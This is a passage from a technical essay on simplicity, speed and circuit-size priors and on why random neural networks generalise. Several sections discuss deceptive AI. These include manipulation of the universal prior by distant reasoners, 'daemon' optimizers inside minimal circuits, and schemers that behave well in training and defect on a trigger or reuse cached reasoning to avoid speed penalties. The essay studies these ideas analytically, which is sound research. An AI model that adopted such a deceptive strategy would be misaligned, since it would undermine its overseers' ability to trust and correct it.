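In June 2018 a user named X4vier posted what the title called weak arguments against Christiano. One was that the beings would struggle to control any simple output channel, because simple rules start reading at the beginning of time, before life exists. Christiano gave the same answer he gave Cohen, that rules starting at the beginning of time don't describe a camera either. X4vier replied that the argument then needs some asymmetry between the two hypotheses. Christiano named three: the beings can pick the least awkward channel, they get the anthropic update, and they can concentrate on important decisions without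 the program having to define "important".

X4vier also doubted that the beings would bother. They would have to simulate a great many universes and would gain only a small influence, shared with rivals who want different things. They might prefer to use the computing power to simulate happy copies of themselves.

Christiano replied that if few civilisations manipulate the prior, each one that does gains a lot, which encourages others to do the same. The gains become small only when manipulators already account for most of the prior, and by then the prior is malign. But he conceded that predicting some data well may require an exact simulation of history that takes a great deal of computation, and that this could make the universal prior benign once it is conditioned on real data.

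Competing manipulators might cancel each other out. To avoid this, Xu suggests that a hundred equally placed civilisations could each act with a probability of 1%. On average, each would then get a hundredth of the gains, a loss of less than 7 bits. The scheme requires civilisations that never communicate to settle on the same arrangement, which is a lot to assume.

### Beings that can't compute the prior

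In August 2024, a user named nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection. No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior. Every universe in the argument is the output of a program, so nobody in any of them can use the prior, and the beings can't simulate anybody who does. They can only find people who use some computable substitute, and someone must still show that influence over the true prior gives the beings influence over the substitute.

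nostalgebraist thought that it wouldn't. People who want answers in a reasonable time would choose a method that favours fast programs. A program that simulates a universe for billions of years before it prints anything would have hardly any weight in such a method. There is also a problem of timing. If the beings simulate a predictor that in turn simulates them, the inner copy runs more slowly than they do. By the time it reaches the moment when they send a certain bit, they have already sent it.

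A commenter answered that the beings could reason about a predictor without running it, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will make the government trust an adviser, and exploit it, without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. Commenters also pointed to reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. They avoid contradictions by answering at random where any definite answer would make itself false. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses a reflective oracle to define a Solomonoff-style mixture over environments with access to that oracle, so predictors and the beings who think about them can belong to one consistent model.

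It isn't clear that the attack works in this model. One participant expected the oracle's answers to be mostly noise, because beings who react to a prediction of their own behaviour can make it false. Another replied that an oracle still gives 99 bits of information if it narrows 2^100 possible actions to two. Both wanted a formal model, but nobody in the discussion had one.

The theorem that Solomonoff's predictor learns any pattern, as stated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), assumes that a computable process generates the data. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its own history comes from a process outside its hypotheses. A world that contains a true Solomonoff predictor therefore violates the theorem's assumption.

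nostalgebraist's objection seems strong against any claim about systems that people might build. It is weaker against the claim about the ideal prior, which is a well-defined mathematical object whatever anybody can compute. Even there, the beings need some reason to expect that their efforts will pay off, and if no universe they can simulate uses the true prior, it's hard to see what that reason would be.

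Wyeth had been sceptical of Christiano's argument but came to accept that it isn't obviously flawed, because Solomonoff's prior doesn't include the assumption that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. But the argument makes strong assumptions about Adversaria, which must be simple, evolve life fairly early and have huge computing power, and whose inhabitants must care a lot about other universes. They may also need to coordinate with manipulators in universes that they can't easily reason about. Wyeth guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

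### What the argument needs from the prior

Christiano wrote that "the entire game is in the constants", so the choice of universal machine is important. In the estimates above, a few dozen bits separate a malign posterior from a harmless one, and changing the machine can easily shift the odds by that much. For example, a machine with our physics and a map of the Earth built in would make the intended hypothesis very short.

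Yet Christiano's argument depends less on the choice of machine than most claims about random programs do. Whatever machine people choose, some universes are simple on it, and beings in those universes have a reason to look for the people who chose it. Xu says this is closer to an existence claim than a claim about all universes, because one suitable universe is enough. Christiano imagined beings who find that one civilisation in a million defines its prior with Turing machines. They can account for this using about 20 bits.

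Christiano used the same point against direct programs like Cohen's. Such a program has to search for predictions that somebody makes with the universal prior, so it has to specify which prior that is. Christiano thought a program that writes the prior out is "already sunk just from the ambiguity in the choice of language". It has to refer instead to whichever prior the people in the simulated world are using, and reasoners can find that out by looking.

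Choosing the machine unpredictably might be a defence. Xu suggests making the choice depend on very precise historical data. The beings would then need an equally precise simulation of our history to know which machine to aim at, and without that knowledge they would lose much of the anthropic update. Some universes might have the resources to run such a simulation, though.

Christiano later generalised the argument into one about bad priors. A universal prior gives some weight to every computable way of predicting, including ways better than its own. Xu illustrates this with an awkward version of Python in which programmers have to type every character ten times. This version can also run ordinary Python supplied as text, so the shortest way to write almost any long program is to switch to ordinary Python at once. The program then loses any safety feature that only the awkward version has.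 Similarly, if "draw a random program" is a poor prior, the best predictor within it may be an agent that has thought of a better prior. That agent predicts well for reasons of its own, and may stop doing so when nobody can check its predictions.

Christiano's preferred remedy is to start with a prior so good that no agent inside it can predict better. He expected the same problem to arise when engineers train neural networks, but thought it unclear how serious it would be in practice. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, also thought the problem was not specific to Solomonoff's prior. In Kosoy's view, it threatens any system that prefers simple explanations, can reason about which universes are likely to simulate it, and treats its own observations as what needs explaining. Another commenter doubted that an agent with humanlike motives would let such abstract reasoning override its attachment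 to the people around it.

This looks very different from the bare-minimum claim that a typical passing program does what the test required and little else. The test accounts for part of the difference, but the prior doesn't, since both cases use program length on a universal machine. Distant reasoners have something to gain when a camera record guides important decisions, but they would gain almost nothing from wrong labels on cat pictures. A picture labeller also has to receive questions, so the reasoners would need an input channel as well as an output channel. Christiano hadn't thought much about that case but would have been surprised if it changed the conclusion.

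Most of the difference comes from unlimited computation. Without a limit on running time, even the cat-picture test selects some strange programs. A program that simulates our physics, finds the Earth and looks up what people there call a cat might take far fewer than the 400,000 bits assumed for a recogniser. The bare-minimum claim doesn't account for programs like this, because a length-based prior depends only on how long a program is, not on how much it computes. zulupineapple was presumably thinking of programs that an engineer could run, and none of those could simulate a universe for long enough for a civilisation to evolve.

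## Charging programs for running time or circuit size

Programs that simulate universes could be serious candidates for predicting a camera's output because the prior did not penalize running time. If the prior also penalizes computation, different programs can rank highest under the same test.

Levin proposed the standard way to combine the two costs. If program p is |p| bits long and takes t steps to produce its output, then

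Levin cost = |p| + log2 t.

Doubling the running time therefore increases the measure by as much as adding one bit to the program. A prior based on this measure gives p the weight 2^-|p| / t. These weights can't sum to more than one, because none exceeds the program's weight under the length-based prior.

In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) combined program length and running time differently, using a procedure that works in phases. In phase i, each program p of up to i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so an extra bit halves its running time. The prior gives phase i a weight of 2^-i and each program that finishes in it a further factor of 2^-|p|, so length counts twice. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) proved that the resulting weight for a program that takes t steps is 2^(-2|p|) / t, up to a constant factor. They also introduced the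 prior based directly on Levin's measure.

Suppose two programs pass the same test. Program A is 1,000 bits long and takes 2^60 steps, while program B is 1,030 bits long and takes 2^10 steps.

| Prior | Cost of A | Cost of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,000 | 1,030 | 2^30 to 1 for A |
| Levin's measure | 1,060 | 1,040 | 2^20 to 1 for B |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2,060 | 2,070 | 2^10 to 1 for A |

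So even two priors that both penalise slow programs can disagree about which of these is more likely.

Penalizing running time does little harm to prediction when a fast program generates the data. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints one bit per step. After a billion steps, its weight under Levin's measure is about 2^-1030, so a predictor based on that prior can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,030 times, compared with 1,000 times under Solomonoff's prior. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable, though Filan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either closely.

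The choice of universal machine matters more here than it did for length alone. A translator adds a fixed number of bits, but it can also slow programs down by an amount that grows with their running time, so no fixed number of bits limits its effect on the odds. If a new machine squares every running time, A takes 2^120 steps and B takes 2^20, and the odds for B under Levin's measure rise from 2^20 to 2^70.

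### Gates instead of steps

A Boolean circuit is a set of gates, such as AND and OR, that turn input bits into output bits without any loops. A two-input gate can compute any of 16 functions, so specifying its function takes 4 bits. If the circuit has up to 1,024 inputs and gates in total, specifying where the gate's two inputs come from takes another 10 bits each. Describing a gate therefore takes 24 bits. If a prior halves a circuit's probability for each bit in its description, every added gate makes the circuit about 17 million times less likely.

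Evan Hubinger points out in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) that gate count can define a prior without a separate penalty for length. Running time alone can't, because infinitely many Turing machines stop after one step. A prior based on running time therefore needs a length penalty too, and someone has to choose how many steps count as much as one bit of length.

Circuit size penalizes running time far more than Levin's measure does. A program can run the same instructions a billion times, but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. Unrolling program A into a circuit would take something like 2^60 gates unless there is a shortcut, whereas Levin's measure adds only 60 bits for all of A's computation.

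This difference matters for programs that plan. A planner can be short because it works out its answers by searching, while a program with stored rules is longer but has less to compute. The factory planner described earlier took 15,100 bits, compared with 18,000 for the rules of thumb. If the planner needs 2^30 steps per decision and the rules need 2^10, Levin's measure reduces the planner's advantage from 2,900 bits to 2,880. Even 2^100 steps, about 10^30, would add only 100 bits. But a circuit for the planner might need a billion gates, so gate count would strongly favour the rules.

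Favouring fast programs can select ones that fail outside the test. *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives the example of a program that has to predict how spheres bounce around in a box. During training, the spheres collide only with their neighbours. The shortest program probably checks every pair of spheres for collisions. A faster program checks only neighbours, so it fails once the spheres mix. If the prior penalises time alone, and does so strongly enough, it favours a lookup table that contains only the training answers. Levin's measure and gate count both penalise a large table, but they can still favour shortcuts that happen to work on the test.

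### Whether the smallest circuit can contain a hostile optimizer

Deception also takes computation. A program that behaves well only to gain power later has to work out that good behaviour serves its purpose, and perhaps check whether it is time to stop. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", meaning an optimizer that performs well in pursuit of some other goal and may stop when circumstances change. He suspected that it could not, because if part of the circuit works out whether to predict well and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip that step and just predict well.

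This is easy to prove in a simple case. Suppose a gate gives the same output on every test input. Replacing it with a constant gives a smaller circuit that still passes. The smallest passing circuit therefore has no gate that only detects a flag that is never 1 during testing, but it could still behave wrongly when the flag is 1. When y1 from the three-bit example is an input, the smallest passing circuit has no gates and computes the reversing rule.

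A daemon might also not be a separate part of the circuit that can simply be cut out. Christiano noted that its reasoning could be mixed up with the useful work, or even cryptographically obfuscated. No efficient procedure could then turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem, which rules out the most natural kind of proof.

Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that for some tasks the answer is yes. The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with an average score of at least B is a learner: it searches for a policy that suits the current task, then runs it. The second is that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive. Hubinger then combines the tasks into one:

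1. Collect the possible situations from all the tasks, and label them so that situations from different tasks remain distinct.
2. At the start, choose one of the original tasks at random, with equal probabilities, and begin in one of its usual starting situations.
3. Keep that task's actions, rewards and probabilities, and never move to another task.
4. Require an expected score of at least B.

A circuit's expected score on the combined task equals its average over the separate tasks, so a circuit that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks has an expected score of 0.8 on the combined one. The same circuits therefore reach B on the combined task as on the average, and the smallest of them is still the learner. The combined task includes the one on which the learner finds a deceptive policy, so the smallest circuit that reaches B on the combined task also behaves deceptively.

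The construction is valid, but its assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. It proves that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive, the set can be turned into a single task whose smallest circuit is also deceptive. A commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so any other trait could take its place. The proof also doesn't use the fact that the circuit searches.

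Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write down a good policy, but the smallest circuit could have one built in. Hubinger answered that stored policies take more space as the number of tasks grows, while one learning algorithm can handle them all. For example, as the number of bowl-shaped functions to minimize grows, a general method such as following the slope downhill would eventually need a smaller circuit than a table of answers. This makes the first assumption plausible for a sufficiently varied set of tasks.

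The second assumption is more speculative. It relies on the observation that a fast search needn't find a fast program. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes a search that adds one candidate program each round and runs every candidate so far for one step. Suppose the candidates are ordered by length. A 10-bit program is roughly the thousandth on the list, so if it needs 500,000 steps, it finishes after about 501,000 rounds. A 20-bit program that needs only ten steps is roughly the millionth, so it finishes after about a million rounds, and the search finds the slow, short program first. Hubinger worries that a learner inside the smallest circuit would likewise favour short programs, and that these could be deceptive. The argument for removing useless gates doesn't help here, because the gates that run a deceptive policy on one task run useful policies on the others.

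Hubinger gives no example of a task on which such a learner would find a deceptive policy, and warns that the argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning. The argument is a good reason not to assume that a small circuit is safe, but it gives no evidence of how common dangerous ones are.

### Mixing speed with simplicity

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, published anonymously in 2022, compares three kinds of planner. An honest planner stores a goal close to the one its trainers intended and pursues it directly. A simple deceptive planner stores a very short goal of its own and has to work out each time that doing well in training will serve this goal. A fast deceptive planner acts like the honest one unless it detects that it is out of training, for instance by seeing the factors of a particular huge number.

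The fast deceptive planner is slightly longer and slower than the honest one, so penalties on length and running time both favour the honest planner. The simple deceptive planner is shorter but slower than the honest one, so the result depends on how bits of length are weighed against steps of running time. The post argues that storing a fact usually incurs a smaller penalty than working it out again, because a search has to consider other candidates along the way, but it calls this intuition vague.

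Under Levin's measure the intuition often fails. If the deceptive planner saves d bits, and its extra reasoning adds r steps to a task that takes t steps, the honest planner is more likely only if

log2((t + r) / t) > d.

To cancel out a saving of 20 bits, the deceptive planner would have to take more than a million times as long as the honest one, because each doubling of its running time cancels out only one bit. If the prior instead charged 24 bits per gate, a single extra gate would be enough. A claim that "a speed prior" disfavours deception therefore needs to specify how the prior charges for speed.

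How the charge treats easy questions also matters. In *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese distinguishes between limiting the maximum computation and penalising the average. Suppose that half the questions need 1,000 steps and the other half need 100. A limit of 1,000 leaves 900 spare steps on each easy question, which a program could use for scheming without penalty. If it used 400 of them each time, its average would rise from 550 steps to 750, which a charge on the average would penalise.

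Memory weakens a penalty on either running time or circuit size. Hubinger observed that a program could work out its trainers' goal once, store the result, and look it up from then on. Deception would then be penalised only for the lookup. Hubinger still thought that putting more weight on speed would probably make systems safer, but doubted that it would solve the problem alone and worried that it might make them less capable.

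In a 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the trade-off between the extra reasoning a schemer needs and the simpler goal it can have. If a network performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence and needs ten of them to decide to behave well in training, the decision uses about 0.1% of its computation. Carlsmith guessed that representing a goal such as honesty would take at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter network. On these figures, the disadvantage of the extra reasoning seems to outweigh the advantage of the simpler goal, although Carlsmith thought both effects could be too small to matter.

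That comparison assumes that a percentage of computation and the same percentage of parameters are about equally valuable. Levin's measure weighs them very differently. Running 0.1% longer adds about 0.0014 bits, while 0.0001% of a trillion parameters is a million parameters. If storing the honest goal took that many, Levin's measure would strongly favour the schemer. The estimate is a reason to doubt that schemers have a large advantage in real training, but it doesn't establish which of the two training favours.

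### What real networks resemble

An ordinary neural network runs all its layers on every input, so a 100-layer network takes as long on an easy picture as on a hard one. Finishing the useful work early has no advantage, and the network cannot perform a computation that needs more than 100 layers in sequence. Running time therefore has a hard limit but no penalty below it, so Levin's measure is a poor description of a single pass through the network.

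Circuit size is a better penalty than running time. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, showed that minimising a weighted sum of the absolute values of a ResNet's parameters roughly amounts to finding the smallest circuit that fits the data. A ResNet is a network in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The circuit found this way can be as large as roughly the square of the minimum size.

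Hubinger raised a practical objection to selecting for small networks. As networks get larger, their errors on new data often fall, rise to a peak when the network is only just large enough to fit the training data, and then fall again. The smallest network that fits the data would be near that peak. A commenter replied that experiments showing this pattern usually vary the width of the layers rather than their number, so they provide little evidence about penalising sequential running time.

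The penalty changes when a network can reuse its weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers transformers, the design behind most language models, that apply one block in a loop and store their weights at a fixed precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest weight norm that computes it, suitably scaled, approaches K / log2 K as K grows. For a program of about a million bits, that is roughly 52,000. Extra passes through the loop add nothing to the norm, so the penalty again depends on program length, not running time.

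Chain of thought also gives a language model a loop, because the model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* describes this as moving transformers towards universal machines. A single pass through a network therefore most resembles a circuit-size prior with a limit on depth, while a model that reasons at length in text is closer to a length-based prior with a limit on running time. The text can also serve as memory, so a model wouldn't need to decide again at every step to behave well in training.

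Jacot's and Musat's results are about the weights with the smallest norm, not weights drawn at random and kept if they pass the test. Musat's preliminary analysis suggests that drawing weights from a bell curve and keeping those that pass would probably not reproduce the posterior of a length-based prior.

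## Random neural networks that label images correctly

Researchers can apply zulupineapple's recipe to neural networks instead of Turing machines by drawing a network's weights at random and keeping the ones that pass. Machine-learning researchers call this guess and check, a name from a paper by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues. They choose a network design, a prior over its weights, and a set of labelled training images. A computer then draws a complete set of weights from the prior and runs the network on every training image. If the network mislabels any image, the computer discards the weights and draws again. It keeps the first network that makes no errors.

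In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) point out that guess and check is rejection sampling, a standard way of drawing from a posterior. Discarding the networks that fail doesn't change the relative probabilities of those that pass, so the method draws from exactly the distribution that zulupineapple defined.

Guess and check, which draws random networks until one labels every training image correctly, is far too slow to be useful. A function that labels each image "cat" or "not cat" by tossing a coin gets all n training labels right with probability 2^-n. Peleg and Hein (2024) ran guess and check in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and use this probability as their baseline. They note that random networks can do even worse on a few images, because the networks may give every image the same label. At 32 images,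 the largest training set they tried, the baseline is about one in four billion. For bigger training sets, researchers have to rely on proofs or indirect estimates.

### From weights to functions

A tiny network shows why equally likely weights don't give equally likely functions. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and a single unit that outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. If w1, w2 and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0 and four always output 1. The other 11 settings compute 11 different functions, such as x1 OR x2. No setting computes the remaining three of the 16 possible functions, which include XOR. If every setting is equally likely, "always 0" has a probability of 44%, compared with 6% if every function were equally likely.

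*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this effect in a larger network, with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. (A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise.) Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly give ten billion different functions.

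Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion sets of weights and found that some functions came up repeatedly. The probability of the rth most common function was close to 1/(89r), which puts the most common one at about 1%. If this curve holds for all 2^128 functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample could show only the first ten or so. The common functions were all simple, in that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. They also tended to have short Boolean formulas, the measure of simplicity in the three-bit example. Replacing the bell curve with a uniform distribution, or changing its spread, made very little difference.

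The tendency of random networks to compute simple functions is known as simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues relate it to a general upper limit on the probability of a function f,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. The limit doesn't prove that a network is biased, but it does imply that any function with a high probability is simple.

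*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) explains why the constant a matters a great deal. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If a is 1, each has a probability of about 2^-K, so every level of complexity gets roughly the same total probability, and the training data can then determine the right level. If a is 0.9, the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K). A function of 120 bits is then still 2^90 times less likely than one of 20 bits, but there are 2^100 times as many functions of 120 bits, so as a group they are about 1,000 times as likely. A network can therefore be far more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, and still compute a complex function most of the time.

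### A small network inside a large one

Buzaglo and colleagues give a counting argument for why simple functions have such high probabilities. Suppose a network with two hidden units labels everything correctly, and we draw random weights for a network with 100 hidden units. Both networks have ten inputs and one output, and each weight has four equally likely values, one of which is zero. The large network computes the same function as the small one if two of its hidden units copy the small network's and the other 98 have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those 98 units can take any of the four values, because the units don't affect the output.

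The large network has 1,100 weights. The copy fixes 22 of them and the zeros fix another 98, which leaves 980 free. At two bits per weight, a random draw therefore computes the small network's function with probability at least 2^-240. A function that needs all 100 hidden units and an exact value for every weight has a probability of about 2^-1,675, because the only settings that compute it are the 100!, or about 2^525, orderings of the units. The free weights correspond to the bits that follow the end of a short program on a universal machine.

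This leads to a theorem about accuracy. Let p be the probability that a single random draw agrees with the correct labels on every input that the source of the training images can produce. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that guess and check returns a network with an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is more than

(−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The proof uses the fact that a correct network always passes the test and turns up after about 1/p draws. Guess and check therefore chooses from roughly 1/p networks, all drawn independently of the training data. A network with an error rate of ε or more passes a test of N examples with probability at most exp(−εN). The chance that any such network passes is therefore at most about exp(−εN)/p, which is small once N is well above −ln p / ε. As with programs, the number of examples needed is proportional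 to the number of bits the prior effectively assigns to the target.

With p = 2^-240, about 3,550 examples are enough for an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. A standard bound based on the total number of weight settings, 2^2,200, would require over 30,000. The theorem also shows that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, the share with an error rate of ε or more typically shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

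In deeper networks, switching off the spare units requires fixing more weights. If two successive hidden layers have 1,000 units each and the small network uses ten in each, the ten copied units in the second layer each need zero weights from the 990 spare units in the first, which fixes about 10,000 weights. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit an adjustable multiplier reduces the number to about 2,100, because a multiplier of zero switches off a whole unit. The large network can still represent the same functions, but the guaranteed minimum probability of simple ones is much higher.

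Nobody knows whether a suitable small network exists for real photographs. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has an error rate of about 30% on ImageNet. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would explain this accuracy if a network with an eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 parameters, labelled every image correctly. A network of that size can compute complicated functions, but no network of any size has achieved zero error on ImageNet. The theorem extends to small networks that make some errors, though the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

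Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related bound that doesn't require a guess about the target's probability. It depends on P, the probability that a random network fits all n training examples:

−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a pass probability P of 2^-1,000, the same as for coin tosses, gives a useless limit of 51% on the expected error. If P is 2^-300, the limit falls to 20%. Using this bound requires an estimate of P, and nobody could measure such a small probability by drawing networks.

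### The accuracy of a typical passing network

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) indirectly measured what guess and check would produce. The volume hypothesis is the claim that, of the weight settings that fit the training data, most, by volume, generalise well. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, each −1 or 1, and its task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. A random walk changed a few weights at a time and tended to move away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. From its path they estimated how many of the 2^75,958 possible weight settings had each combination, which took hundreds of hours per network.

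The table gives the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. Guessing would give 10%.

| Training images | Basic network | With an extra layer | With a wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 30.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 70.5% | 68.7% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 77.1% |

The number of networks fell rapidly on either side of these values, so a random passing network would almost certainly have close to the accuracy in the table. Results were similar for photographs of clothing, where the basic network's accuracy was 31.7% after 30 images and 67.3% after 600. A random network that passes a very short test is therefore a poor classifier, like the random program that passes with a thousand cat pictures. Accuracy improves quickly with more images, in line with the volume hypothesis, but networks trained by gradient descent did better in every case.

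### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The embedding argument needs weights that can be exactly zero. If weights vary continuously, an exact zero has probability zero, so the set of exact copies has no volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, solve this problem for networks of ReLU units. They give each spare unit a strongly negative bias and only tiny weights from the copied units, so its total input is negative and its output is always zero. Its outgoing weights can take any value, since they only multiply zero. The copied weights can also vary slightly, provided that the network's output barely changes. Each weight now has a range of permitted values, and together these ranges have a positive volume.

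Madhow and Wang prove that a network drawn uniformly from those that fit the training data has, with high probability, an error rate of at most the order of

w·d·W·D / n,

where

- n is the number of training examples,
- W and D are the width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers) of the network whose weights are drawn, and
- w and d are the width and depth of a smaller network that gives the right answers.

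This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. An answer counts as an error if it is off by more than a chosen tolerance τ, and the small network must stay within τ/2. A similar result holds for classification, where a network passes if its largest output always belongs to the correct class. The factor d comes from the worst case, in which the effect of small changes to the weights grows exponentially from layer to layer. A much smaller factor can replace it for small networks that are less sensitive to such changes.

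Suppose the large network has ten layers of 1,000 units and the small one has three layers of ten. Then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has over nine million weights. But the full bound also includes logarithms. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range, and a tolerance of one in a million, they raise the 300,000 to about 12 million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore explains why a small solution matters more than the size of the large network, but it doesn't guarantee good accuracy from a realistic number of examples.

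The second main theorem in *Deep lifts* allows for wrong labels. An adversary may alter m of the n training labels by limited amounts, and the drawn network has to fit the altered labels too. Its error rate against the true function is then at most of the order of

W·(w·D + m)·d / n.

The proof adds a narrow set of units to the small network. These units produce a sharp spike around each altered example and leave the output unchanged elsewhere. A fairly small network can therefore fit the errors, although the drawn network need not work this way. The large network has to be wide enough to hold the small network and about m/D spikes per layer.

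If a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong, more data no longer brings the bound down to zero. In the example above, the part of the bound due to wrong labels exceeds 100% if at least one label in 3,000 is wrong. So the theorem is mainly informative for narrow networks or nearly clean data.

### Changing the weight scale or the design

Both theorems take the network's design as given. To test how much the prior depends on that design, Mingard and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units, which squash their total input into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the weights from a bell curve and varied only its standard deviation, σ_w, from 1 to 8. Large weights make such a network chaotic, so small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

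At σ_w = 1, each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that nearly all the draws were complex.

Mingard and colleagues then fitted both networks to 64 of the 128 possible inputs, using a form of gradient descent, and tested them on the other 64. When the target was simple, the network with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than the other network. When it was very complex, both did badly. A uniform draw from the 2^64 functions that fit the data did no better than chance. In an experiment with 100 training inputs, every solution among 10,000 samples at σ_w = 1 had a complexity of about 70 or less on their scale, and every solution among 10,000 samples at σ_w = 8 had a complexity of about 70 or more. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images,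 accuracy also fell as σ_w or the number of layers increased.

This is a problem for zulupineapple's claim that only convoluted distributions would change the conclusions. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 is no more convoluted than one with a standard deviation of 1, yet the same test selects very different functions under the two priors. Mingard and colleagues do call the wider prior "more artefactual", and engineers normally start from smaller weights. But engineers do this because smaller weights work on real data, which nobody could tell from the shape of the distribution alone.

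With ReLU units, σ_w had almost no effect, so the influence of weight scale depends on the network's design. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared designs by drawing random weights, evaluating each network on a grid of inputs, and measuring how rapidly the output varied and how well it compressed. ReLU networks almost always computed simple functions, at every depth and weight scale tested. Networks with tanh or sine units computed much more complex functions as the weights or the number of layers increased. Two common components reduced complexity. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, removed the effect of weight scale, and residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, kept functions simple at any depth. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, increased complexity.

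Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for slow variation over fast. Its weights set the strengths of a fixed collection of waves, and with random weights its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it "practically useless". When they repeated Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check experiment with it, the networks that fitted the training data no longer generalised. Guess and check therefore works well only if the network's design already favours functions like the target. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU units and residual connections became popular partly for this reason, as engineers kept whatever worked on real data.

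The evidence on width is mixed. Width had no effect on complexity in Teney and colleagues' experiments, while Pakman and colleagues' wider binary networks were slightly more accurate in most cases. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that for matrix factorization, where a model learns a table of numbers as a product of several matrices, guess and check gets worse with greater width and better with greater depth. This model is much simpler than an image classifier, but the result shows that extra width is not always harmless.

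### Inputs unlike the training images

The theorems of Buzaglo and colleagues and of Madhow and Wang, like the bound for programs, guarantee accuracy only on new inputs from the same source as the training data. If every training image has the flag at 0, a network that is always wrong when the flag is 1 can still have an error rate of zero on such inputs.

The same is true of the small network in the embedding argument. It only has to be correct on inputs that the source can produce, so a small network that computes the reversing rule meets this condition as well as one that computes the intended rule. The probability p in the first theorem also includes every network that agrees with the correct labels on the source, even if it behaves badly on other inputs. A high p therefore guarantees that the drawn network will be accurate on ordinary images, but doesn't determine which of the accurate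 networks is drawn.

Networks with a detector for some unusual input probably make up a smaller share than networks without one. In the example with 100 hidden units, using one more of them as a detector fixes ten more weights, which lowers the guaranteed probability by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. But the guaranteed probability is only a lower limit. A detector might work with many different values of its weights, in which case the actual reduction would be much smaller. A lower limit on the probability of the correct function is enough to bound the error rate, but calculating the odds between a plain network and one with a detector requires good estimates of both probabilities.

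An experiment by Teney and colleagues shows that a network's design can determine which of two rules it learns when both fit the training data. They placed a coloured band beside each handwritten digit and made the correct output a number proportional to both the digit and the intensity of the colour, so a network could fit the training data using either. They tested each network on images where only the colour, or only the digit, still matched the correct output. Networks with the strongest bias towards simple functions relied on the colour, which is the easier rule. Those with a moderate bias did best on the digits, and accuracy on the digits fell again for networks with a weaker bias. The networks were trained by gradient descent, but the complexity of their untrained versions was a good predictor of which rule they learned.

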